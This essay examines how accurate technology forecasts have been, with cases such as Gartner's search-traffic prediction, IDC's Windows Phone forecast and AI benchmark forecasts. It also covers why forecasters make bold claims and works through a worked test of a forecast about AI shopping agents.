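Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. This makes forecasters sound less optimistic than they were, because timing errors can be measured only for events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 had come true at some point and 187 had not. Most of those 187 were for things that had not arrived by 2018, so the average error leaves them out. Expert forecasts are the most extreme example. Only 19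 of 58 came true, and those did so an average of six years earlier than predicted.

### Who does the marking?

Forecasters who grade their own predictions tend to report better results than Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener. Andy Hines, a futurist, wrote on the blog Andy Hinesight that he and his colleagues had scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%, with 3% plainly wrong. They may have been better forecasters, made easier predictions, or graded themselves leniently.

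The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is an example of strict self-marking. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades all of them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half. Fye and colleagues' results suggest that these forecasts should have been more accurate than the others in the table because they looked only a year ahead, but they may also have been bolder.

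| Checked by | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 on all subjects, for ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Mullins | The 128 of these about technology | The same | 37% |
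| State of AI Report | 69 about AI, for one year ahead | The report's own verdict | 48% |

These rates depend heavily on how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can score 100% by predicting things that are nearly certain, and Muehlhauser points out that the old studies don't compare the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the latest trend. A reader can use the table as a starting point, but a forecast of dramatic change should get a lower probability than a forecast that an existing trend will continue.

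Lists of forecasts also leave out the changes that nobody forecast. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found this gap when he reviewed Gartner's hype cycle, an annual chart that shows how far each new technology has moved from early excitement through disappointment to ordinary use, and how many years it still needs. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) reprints the opening of his essay. His firm, Icon Ventures, summed up the predictions' record as "Not that well". More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, over 50 of them for only one year, and only a handful had moved along the curve as Gartner expected. Some of the most important technologies never appeared. *Worth Reading* (2020) summarizes this by saying that nobody noticed them "even when they were becoming mainstream". Mullany did not use a fixed rule for hits, so his review gives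 no success rate to compare with the others.

### Two forecasts about phones

In April 2010, a Morgan Stanley team led by Mary Meeker, who later put Ng's forecast on her slides, predicted that within five years more people would use the internet on mobile devices than on computers. According to comScore, this happened in 2014, months before the deadline.

By StatCounter's count of page views, phones and tablets did not overtake computers until October 2016, about a year and a half after Morgan Stanley's deadline. The forecast was about users, though, so comScore's date is the right one to use. An advertiser who read the forecast as being about page views would have moved the budget to mobile too early.

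Morgan Stanley had two advantages over the people who forecast voice search and bots. It was extending a trend it could measure, since smartphone sales were already growing quickly. It was also predicting adoption, so its forecast could come true even if people kept using their computers, as most did. The research firm eMarketer estimated that American adults spent 2.4 hours a day online on computers in both 2010 and 2015, while their time on mobile devices rose from 0.4 hours to 2.8.

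IDC, another analyst firm, forecast in March 2011 that Microsoft's Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the smartphone market in 2015, ahead of the iPhone's 15.3%. IDC later put Windows Phone's actual share at about 2%. Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, had agreed a month before the forecast to put Microsoft's software on its smartphones. The forecast depended on Nokia's customers staying, but most of them bought Android phones.

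The growth rate that IDC's forecast required would have given some warning. IDC put Microsoft's share at 5.5% in 2011 and forecast 20.9% for 2015, so the log odds had to rise by 0.38 a year. That is slower than Ng's forecast needed, but Microsoft's share had been falling. By Gartner's count, it went from 8.7% in 2009 to 4.2% in 2010, a drop of 0.78 in the log odds. Gartner still forecast 19.5% for 2015, a month after IDC. Both firms were relying on the Nokia deal, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

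IDC was nearly right about the iPhone, whose share in 2015 was about 16%. In June 2011 it forecast that companies would ship 982 million smartphones in 2015, but they shipped about 1.43 billion. It also greatly overestimated how many people would choose Microsoft's smartphones.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too low, as IDC's shipment figure was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had been among the furthest off, along with the general public. He found that AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

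The clearest misses concern benchmarks, sets of test problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd made a bolder forecast than most, predicting that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

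Todd gives two reasons for his error. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. If a model had gone from 2% to 4%, he would have expected its next step to be from 10% to 12%, but an equally large step would take it from 10% to about 20%. A logistic curve gives a similar result, since going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log odds, and adding the same amount at 10% gives 18%.

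AI revenue and adoption also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

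Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and people who had followed AI closely did better elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a survey about the end of 2025 was 40% for FrontierMath, and models scored 40.7%. The median forecast was also nearly right for RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The large errors were underestimates, by about 13 percentage points for a test of computer use and by 20 for Cybench, a test of hacking.

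Formal tournaments have found errors in the same direction as Todd. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute now surveys a standing panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its members raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. This shows that they now think they were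 too cautious, although most of the forecasts haven't come due.

Forecasters aren't always this far off when they give probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were consistently biased. Many of the questions were about events only hours or days away, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts made several years ahead.

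### Are forecasts of displacement usually too high?

These cases suggest that people generally underestimate a new technology's abilities and revenue and overestimate how much it will replace older products. Combining them with the forecasts about push media, voice shopping and search gives a rough test of this pattern.

| Subject | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | | Epoch AI's survey on FrontierMath | Todd on FrontierMath; researchers on open mathematics problems; the 2022 tournament on three benchmarks |
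| Revenue | Yankee Group on push media; OC&C on voice shopping; possibly Todd on AI companies | | Superforecasters on OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Adoption | | Morgan Stanley on mobile internet users | IDC on smartphone shipments; most forecasters on AI at work |
| Displacement | Kelly and Wolf on the browser; IDC on Windows Phone; Gartner on search volume | | News leaders on their search traffic, so far |

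The rule doesn't hold for revenue. Forecasters expected far too much from push media and voice shopping and too little from AI companies, which suggests that they misjudged the products rather than being systematically too cautious about sales.

The evidence about abilities comes entirely from AI in the past few years. Forecasters who expected the old pace to continue were wrong about many benchmarks at once for the same reason, so their misses count as closer to one case than three. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in every field except computing. Even for AI, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

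For displacement, three cases support the rule and one, the news leaders' forecast, goes against it, since publishers are losing search visits faster than the leaders expected. But all four forecasts are well known, and a prediction that an old product will disappear gets more attention than a dull one that turns out to be right. People did stop buying compact cameras once they had good ones in their phones, and shipments of digital cameras fell from about 121 million in 2010 to about 8 million in 2021. Any list of the most famous failed predictions will leave out changes like this.

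Better support comes from Wise's finding that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. The same pattern appears in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judged that the scenario's technical forecasts had mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves, agents, and training runs of about the right size. Its political and cultural forecasts had mostly not held up, including a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. However, Wise and Nardo both measured accuracy, and a forecast can be inaccurate because it is too low.

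Forecasts of displacement are likely to be too high because displacement requires several things to happen. For a chatbot to replace a search engine, it has to answer well, people have to try it, they have to keep using it, and the search engine has to fail to copy it. If each of these has a 70% chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all four is 24%. A forecaster who considers only that the chatbot answers well will give a much higher figure. Google did copy the chatbots, and its query count kept growing.

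## Who gains from a bold prediction?

People who predict dramatic change often benefit from the prediction whether or not it comes true. They may sell the new technology or advice on coping with it, or they may want attention. Most of the people and companies that made the predictions about voice, bots and search stood to gain in one of these ways.

| Who | What they said | What they stood to gain |
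|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Half of queries will use speech or images | Ran Baidu's speech and image research |
| Sam Lessin | Bots will be more disruptive than apps were | Was building Fin, a conversational assistant |
| Christi Olson | Half of searches will be by voice | Worked for Microsoft, which made the voice assistant Cortana |
| Gartner | Search volume will drop 25% | Sold research and conference places on the subject |
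| Marketing agencies | Search is about to change | Sell businesses help with the change |
| Google | Searches are growing | Needs advertisers and investors to believe it |

Lessin was open about this interest, calling Fin "my company" in the mid-2016 review from Slow Ventures. The review explains why software-only bots were struggling, then describes Fin's mix of people and software as a way to make bots seem more intelligent. Its account of what had gone wrong with bots was honest, but it was also an argument for Fin.

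The press release in which Gartner forecast the 25% drop also promoted a Gartner marketing conference in Texas the following month, in the subheading and with a hashtag in the closing section. Gartner (2025) presented its ten top predictions for 2026 and beyond at one of its own conferences.

Agencies and trade publications gain from repeating predictions as well as making them. A business that expects its customers to stop typing may want its website rewritten, and the agency that warned it is well placed to get the work. Publishers can also gain links from other sites, which search engines treat as a sign that a page is worth showing, so a popular statistic can raise a publisher's ranking even if it is wrong. After Brodie Clark found that comScore had never made the voice forecast, he joked that the only fact in the story was the "incredible amount of backlinks" it had brought Campaign,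 the magazine that published Olson's article.

Search Engine Land's *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?* warned in 2024 that Gartner's number was only a guess, then linked to the site's own guides on preparing for AI search. Semrush owns Search Engine Land and supplied the data for the 2026 keyword study that the site published with Fractl. Both of that study's headlines suited a company like Semrush, since a 29% decline is a reason to buy new tools and a flat total is a reason to keep spending on search.

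### Does an interest make a claim false?

A claim can be true even if the person making it gains from it. The people with the best information about a technology often work on it, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave a reader mostly with people who know less. Ng knew far more than most marketers about how quickly speech recognition was improving, and only Google can count its own queries. Google had an interest in denying that search was collapsing, but independent panels found no collapse either.

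It helps to ask whether the same person would have made the claim if it were false. Google would want to report growth in any year, so a statement that queries are growing is weak evidence on its own. David Marcus had reason to promote bots, so his admission that they were overhyped, five months after he opened Messenger to them, is more convincing.

Google stood to gain from Prabhakar Raghavan's remark that young people looked for lunch on TikTok, even though it seemed to embarrass the company. The US government was suing Google at the time for monopolising search, and evidence of strong competitors helped the company's defence.

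### How analyst firms make and sell predictions

Analyst firms sell forecasts directly. *Industry Analysts* (Williams and Pollock, 2015) draws on more than 100 hours of observing analysts at conferences and on interviews with over 20 of them. The analysts' readers include heads of corporate IT departments, teams choosing expensive software, the vendors who sell it, and investors. In 2013 Gartner had revenue of $1.78 billion, about 39% of the market and six times that of Forrester, its nearest rival.

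These firms have to defend some of their judgments much harder than others. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes an English council that asked Gartner about a little-known software supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. Another analyst met the supplier and was impressed, but the council still turned it down. Gartner also ranks suppliers in a chart called the Magic Quadrant, and those ranked badly complain. One told a customer that it had disproved "every single sentence" of an analyst's comments.

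Predictions about the industry's future attracted much less scrutiny. Pollock and Williams call them "visions let loose" because Gartner seemed to launch them without building on or defending them. At a conference, a Gartner analyst went through some of his old slides with an audience of more than 200. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands when he asked whether this had happened, so he asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online. A few more hands went up, and he said part of the prediction was coming true.

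The audience laughed along, and the failed forecast didn't seem to hurt the analyst. A software supplier has a reason to argue with a bad Gartner ranking because it loses sales, but nobody in that room had lost enough to complain about a forecast for 2001. Search Engine Land gives a simpler explanation, that analyst firms get away with mistakes because people rarely check their old predictions.

Gartner's main defence is its review process. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that a report took 42 days to publish and had to pass two peer reviews and then more senior reviewers. Up to 17 people might review a controversial report. When Tech Monitor asked how analyst firms justify their predictions, Gartner also cited its "rigorous" peer review. Review can catch a weak argument before publication, but it can't show whether the firm's earlier predictions came true.

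Alan Antin, the analyst behind the search forecast, told Kantrowitz that Gartner chose the 25% figure "just through internal debate" (*Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*). Somebody had first proposed a higher number. The analysts had considered events that could suddenly move searches away from Google, such as Apple building a chatbot into the iPhone, and how likely each was. Antin called the method "not tremendously scientific".

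An estimate of this kind may be an average that matches none of the possible outcomes. Suppose Apple has a 50% chance of making the change, and that the change would cut searches by half. The average fall is 25%, but the actual fall would be either 50% or nothing. The estimate would still be useful for planning to a company that knew about both cases. The press release mentioned neither Apple nor any probability.

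Gartner's second defence to its clients is that a prediction doesn't have to be right. In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, a set of slides for a Gartner webinar, Duncan (2022) told them that the point was "to provoke thinking" and advised them to watch for early signs of whether each prediction was coming true. One possible answer to a poll question about how they used the predictions was as "quotable quotes" to make a business case more credible.

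Provoking thought is a reasonable aim in a planning meeting, but a prediction judged that way can hardly fail. One of Duncan's slides predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds. That would be about two billion people, and nothing close to it has happened. Another slide predicted that 5% of workers would routinely use AI against their employer's wishes by 2026, which was probably far too low. Both predictions may have provoked useful discussions, but people who read "Gartner says" in a newspaper or a business case don't usually see the advice that came with the slides.

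The clients who spoke to Tech Monitor didn't rely much on predictions. Greg Morley, head of IT at the housing company United Living, said a prediction sometimes added weight to a business case but that advice from peers was worth more. Shaun Le Geyt of the charity Parkinson's UK said reports and access to an analyst cost ten or twelve thousand pounds, and found that the reports didn't fit the charity's plans. These are only a few people's opinions, but they suggest that a firm can keep selling research even if its predictions are inaccurate, perhaps because clients are paying for the rankings or for someone to call.

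### Why forecasters who agree make different forecasts

A forecaster can gain from an unusual prediction without a stake in the technology. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and beliefs. Their employers want accurate forecasts and the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. Forecasters who make the same correct prediction share that publicity.

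If only publicity matters, the expected reward for predicting an outcome x is

P · f(x) / n(x)

where P is the value of the publicity, f(x) is the probability of the outcome, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict it. Whenever one outcome offers a higher expected reward than another, forecasters switch to it until the rewards are equal. With N forecasters, this happens when n(x) = N · f(x), so that the number predicting each outcome is proportional to its probability.

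Suppose ten forecasters all think there is an 80% chance that most people will still type their searches in five years, and a 20% chance that most will speak them. Those who turn out to be right split publicity worth $10,000. If all ten predict typing, each can expect 80% of $1,000, or $800. One who switches to speech has a 20% chance of getting the whole $10,000, for an expected $2,000.

The forecasters end up with eight predicting typing and two predicting speech. Each of the eight has an 80% chance of $1,250, and each of the two has a 20% chance of $5,000, so everyone expects $1,000. Nobody gains by switching, because a third forecaster predicting speech would expect only $667 and a ninth predicting typing would expect $889. A reader would see two experts forecasting the end of typing and assume that experts disagree, although all ten think typing will probably win.

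Forecasters have more reason to be accurate when mistakes are expensive. If each wrong forecast costs $500, only one of the ten predicts speech. If it costs more than $2,000, none of them do. Laster and colleagues modeled this trade-off between accuracy and publicity with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. They predicted that forecasters whose employers care most about publicity would stray furthest from the average forecast.

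Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of annual American economic growth from 1976 to 1995, which 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators. Industrial companies, which mostly use forecasts for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points and had the largest errors. This fits the model, but independent forecasters may simply have had fewer staff and worse information.

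The study found little sign that forecasters' industries made their growth forecasts consistently higher or lower. But nearly every business benefits when the economy grows, whereas Baidu stood to gain far more than most companies from a switch to spoken search.

In this model, an unusual forecast has to come true to earn anything. Laster and colleagues also considered a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. It holds that journalists call people because their opinions are extreme, whether or not those opinions prove correct. This seems closer to the market for technology predictions. Gartner's forecast made headlines in February 2024, almost two years before the start of 2026, when it could first be checked.

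Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that competition and concern for reputation can push forecasters in opposite directions. Suppose most people expect searches to grow by 5%, while an analyst's own survey points to a 25% fall. If the general expectation deserves three times as much weight as the survey, the honest forecast is a fall of 2.5%:

(3 × 5 − 25) / 4 = −2.5

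In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, the analyst gains by differing from the other forecasters and so gives the survey more weight. With equal weights, the forecast becomes a 10% fall.

An analyst who mainly wants to seem well informed has a reason to do the opposite. If clients believe that every forecast is honest, they will work out from a forecast of −2.5% that the survey pointed to −25%, and think less of the analyst if searches hold up. The analyst's own best guess is −2.5%, so it is safer to pretend that the survey pointed there too and publish a forecast of 3.1% growth. But clients eventually expect this, and can no longer work out what the survey found. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts then become vaguer, but not biased in either direction. That could be one reason why some experts prefer to say that search will "evolve".

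Studies of professional forecasters support the contest model, because high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low. Both models leave out forecasters who profit when their audience acts on a prediction, as Baidu or Fin might have done. The models therefore show that people would make bold forecasts even if they had nothing else to sell.

The basic models also assume that a forecast can't affect the outcome, which isn't always true. Pollock and Williams discuss Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that computer chips would keep improving at a steady rate. Companies believed it and invested accordingly, which helped it come true. Forecasts about bots similarly led developers to rush to build them for Messenger, but couldn't make people use them.

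### What one correct call is worth

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting something surprising can be a sign of poor judgment, even though it makes a forecaster seem worth listening to next time. They tested this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal.

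*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. In the last period of the data, the most accurate forecaster was Sung Won Sohn, who had correctly expected high inflation after meeting a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

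Careful forecasters seldom predict rare events, because the evidence seldom justifies it. Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasters are reckless and predict an upheaval half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 80 are careful and foresee only 5% of upheavals. When an upheaval comes, ten reckless forecasters and four careful ones will, on average, have predicted it. Anyone who hires one of those 14 at random has a 71% chance of getting a reckless one.

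The result depends on how hard the event is to foresee. If the careful forecasters could predict a quarter of upheavals, 20 of them would be right, and only a third of the successful forecasters would be reckless. Denrell and Fang's argument is therefore strongest for forecasts based on poor evidence, such as how people will use a product that hardly exists. It applies less to forecasts like Morgan Stanley's about the mobile internet, which extended a measurable trend.

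A critic on the website Daily Speculations objected that the Wall Street Journal data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the study used an unfamiliar measure. The longer Blue Chip record shows a similar pattern, though. Of 38 organisations, four beat the average forecast between 1977 and 1986 and ten beat it between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods.

Poor judgment may not fully explain why some forecasters have spectacular successes but poor records. Denrell chose the Wall Street Journal's forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic. But Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same newspaper's survey as an example of a contest, in which forecasters gain by exaggerating their differences. Some of the forecasters with poor records may have understood the evidence and gambled. Readers should be wary of them in either case. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal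 Ball* reports Fang's warning that forecasting awards could end up going to "a procession of cranks".

### What would make accuracy pay?

Published scores would help, because a forecaster with one famous success would have to show the failures too. Some organisations already mark their own predictions. Forrester publicly reviewed its 2019 predictions for heads of IT, and the IEEE Computer Society (2019) gave its technology predictions for that year a B. In 2026, the futurist Jim Carroll started grading 20 years of his own predictions. In *Anyone can make a prediction*, Carroll (2026) promotes a client list that includes NASA and admits that "most futurists never get graded".

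A forecaster's accuracy score can also be an advertisement. Nucleus Research's *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* criticised Gartner, IDC and Forrester for not publishing their records, then announced that 94.2% of its own 120 predictions (113) had been accurate. That is about twice the success rate of the State of AI Report's forecasts. To find out whether the score reflects skill, an outsider would need to mark the full list of predictions, with their original wording and dates.

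Morley told Tech Monitor that he would happily subscribe to an independent review of analysts' predictions, although he hadn't bought any analyst reports in five years. Such a review should report each firm's average error over many forecasts rather than award a prize for the single best one, which would reward exaggeration.

Forecasters who bet on their predictions lose money when they are wrong. Both sides also have to agree on how the bet will be settled, so they would have had to define "traditional" search before betting on Gartner's 25% forecast. But the stake has to be large compared with the value of the publicity to change what people predict. In the example with ten forecasters, a wrong forecast had to cost more than $2,000, a fifth of the value of the publicity, before everyone would predict the more likely outcome. A consultant who gets $50,000 of new business from a striking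 prediction can afford to lose a $1,000 bet on it.

Losing a bet may not hurt a forecaster's reputation much either. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, after allowing for inflation. The prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich won a MacArthur fellowship the same year.

Corrections are easier to make than bets, but the people best placed to make them often have little reason to. comScore corrected the voice forecast only for people who asked, which didn't help readers who didn't know to ask. A note at the top of Olson's article would have reached everyone who followed a link to it, and Campaign would have kept the links. Gartner could add a similar note to its press release. Antin told Kantrowitz in 2024 that the firm would probably update the 25% figure the following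 year, but readers who reach the original release through an old article need to see the update there.

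## How should a forecast of AI deployment be made and read?

Few forecasters publish their scores, so readers have to test a forecast about AI themselves. The failures of earlier predictions suggest eight steps for doing this, which forecasters can also use.

1. Name the kind of claim. Headlines often announce that a new product is displacing an old one when the evidence shows only that some people have tried it, as with PointCast's 1.7 million downloads.
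2. Fix the measure, the source and the date. Gartner never defined "traditional" search, so people can still argue about its 25% forecast.
3. Find the current share, counted in the same way as the forecast. Ng's starting figure covered speech alone, but the 50% included images.
4. Calculate the required growth rate between the two shares.
5. Compare that rate with past changes that had similar causes. Phones spread quickly partly because people wanted them for many other things besides the Web.
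6. Ask whether the company under threat can adopt the technology itself. Google put generated answers on its own results page, and people kept using Google.
7. Separate added use from displaced use, because many people who took up chatbots didn't search any less.
8. Give a probability, and a range for the result. Without them, nobody can tell a confident forecast from a guess.

### Where do purchases end?

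Suppose a consultant tells a shoe company that by April 2030 a quarter of American consumers will finish their purchases inside an AI tool. The consultant starts from Fractl's survey of April 2026, in which 5% of 1,004 consumers said their purchases ended in an AI tool. The others named online retailers (46%), brands' own websites (23%), physical shops (17%) and social networks (8%).

The forecast is about a share of people, but the shoe company would care more about a share of sales, which could be very different. The company could also lose nothing if the forecast came true, because an AI tool may buy the same shoes from it that the customer would have chosen without the tool.

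"Inside an AI tool" needs a definition too. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates three things that holiday reports often mix up: visits by shoppers who click a link in an AI assistant, purchases that AI influenced, and orders that an agent places itself. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 80% of agents' orders in the week of November 23 went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent filled in the forms as a person would, and 20% used a direct connection between the agent and the shop's checkout. A customer who tells Meta's agent Muse to buy shoes from a brand's website could therefore truthfully say the purchase ended in either "brand website" or "AI tool".

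Measuring agents' share by spending instead of orders also changes the result. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218 during the 2026 holiday season, compared with $98 for a direct purchase, so agents' share of spending was more than twice their share of orders.

A clearer survey question would be "Who submitted the order for the last thing you bought, you or an AI tool?" The answers would approximate the share of purchases ordered by AI tools, although someone who buys every day would count only as much as someone who buys once a month.

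### Why 5% is a weak base

Five percent of 1,004 people is about 50. If Fractl had picked them at random, the true share would be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, allowing for the margin of error. To go from 5% to 25% in four years, the log odds have to rise by 0.46 a year. The rate is 0.54 if the starting share is 3.7%, and 0.40 if it is 6.4%.

The sample probably wasn't random, and that matters more. Fractl didn't publish how it recruited respondents or worded the question, and 49% of the respondents were millennials. About 82% said their purchases ended online, while the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put online sales at 17.1% of American retail sales in the second quarter. Some of that gap comes from cars and petrol, which the Census Bureau counts and people rarely buy online. But the gap also suggests that Fractl's respondents were thinking of the kind of thing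 they buy on the internet, or that they buy far more there than most people.

The timing raises another doubt. In April 2026 Muse and OpenAI's Dots didn't exist, and OpenAI had just decided to let merchants use their own checkouts. Few tools could take a payment, so some of the 50 people may have meant that a chatbot recommended the product. Others may have clicked the wrong answer. A few careless respondents can double a figure that should have been 2.5%, though they hardly affect one of 46%.

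Payment records give a much lower starting point. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same days a year earlier. If the total didn't change, agents' share was 0.05%. To reach 25% in four years, the log odds would have to rise by 1.6 a year.

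Both figures could be accurate. One counts people who say they finish purchases in an AI tool, whatever they mean by that, and the other counts dollars that an agent spent. A consultant who uses the survey to tell the shoe company that a quarter of its sales will come through AI has switched from counting people to counting dollars.

### How fast have shopping habits changed before?

Online retail is the obvious comparison, because people also had to trust a new way of paying for things. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database, has the Census Bureau's quarterly figures back to 1999 in *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*. The page-view figures for phones and tablets come from StatCounter, and those for shopping on mobile devices come from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which draws on visits to American retail sites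 that use Adobe's software.

| Change | Period | Share | Yearly rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online share of US retail sales | Late 1999 to late 2011 | 0.6% to 5.1% | 0.18 |
| Online share of US retail sales | Late 2011 to early 2026 | 5.1% to 16.9% | 0.09 |
| Phones' and tablets' share of web page views | January 2012 to October 2016 | 8.5% to just over 50% | About 0.5 |
| Mobile share of Cyber Monday online sales | 2023 to 2026 | 54.3% to 59.0% | 0.06 |
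| The consultant's forecast | April 2026 to April 2030 | 5% to 25% | 0.46 |

Online retail had almost the same share in late 2011 as AI tools have in Fractl's survey, and more than 14 years later it hadn't reached 25%. If AI tools grow at the rate online retail has since 2011, they will take about 20 years to reach 25%. For the consultant to be right, AI tools have to spread about as fast as phones did between 2012 and 2016.

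Phones seem the more hopeful comparison, since trying an AI tool takes minutes and many people already have one. But StatCounter counted page views, which don't require a purchase. By 2023 mobile devices already accounted for more than half of Cyber Monday's online sales, and their share has risen slowly since.

The forecast is harder to read if existing retailers adopt the technology. Amazon, Google and PayPal are all developing shopping agents, according to McKinsey's report *The agentic commerce opportunity*. If Amazon's customers start telling an assistant in Amazon's app to reorder their coffee, a survey may still count them under "online retailers". Their habits would have changed as the consultant predicted, but the share of shoppers using online retailers would stay the same.

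### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading at the usual pace for a new technology. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and from people and organisations changing what they do. Methods can improve in months, but in their view the later stages depend on habits, training, rules and the redesign of work, so they expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory, which took them nearly 40 years.

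Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer had. Most of those people used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. People could also try a chatbot for free, whereas a computer was expensive, so trying a chatbot was weaker evidence of how much somebody wanted it.

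The record on voice search fits their argument. Speech recognition improved about as quickly as Ng had hoped, and people still typed.

The newest shopping figures can support either side. Adobe found that visits to American shops from AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday, and that those visitors were 72% more likely to buy than others, up from 17% a year earlier. Salesforce, which runs online shops for many retailers, found that traffic from AI chats grew 150% to 428% a year in every quarter it measured, while total traffic grew by no more than the low double digits. When a source's share of visits is tiny, the log odds of that share rise by roughly the logarithm of the source's growth relative to the total. If all visits grew by 10%, a 91% rise in AI visits would raise the log odds by about 0.55 a year, which is faster than the consultant's forecast requires.

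But Adobe also reported that these visits grew 1,373% over two years, a 14.7-fold rise. They grew 1.91-fold in the latest year, so they had grown about 7.7-fold the year before, and growth has slowed sharply. The visits are also referrals, so any purchase was still completed on the shop's own site.

Orders placed by agents themselves are growing much faster. Forter's network had 197 times as many in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, but Forter does not report the number of orders. If agents' spending through Stripe had grown as fast, it would have been only about $100,000 a year earlier.

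Surveys of shoppers measure something broader, and their results disagree. A report by McKinsey and the trade group ICSC, summarised by Customer Experience Dive, found that 68% of consumers had used an AI tool in their shopping in the past three months. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had ever used AI for a shopping task. The share who used AI in the past three months can't exceed the share who ever used it, so the surveys must have counted different people or different tools. Neither figure shows that people will let AI pay. According to Wahba, only 23% of adults trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them, which is less than the consultant's 25%.

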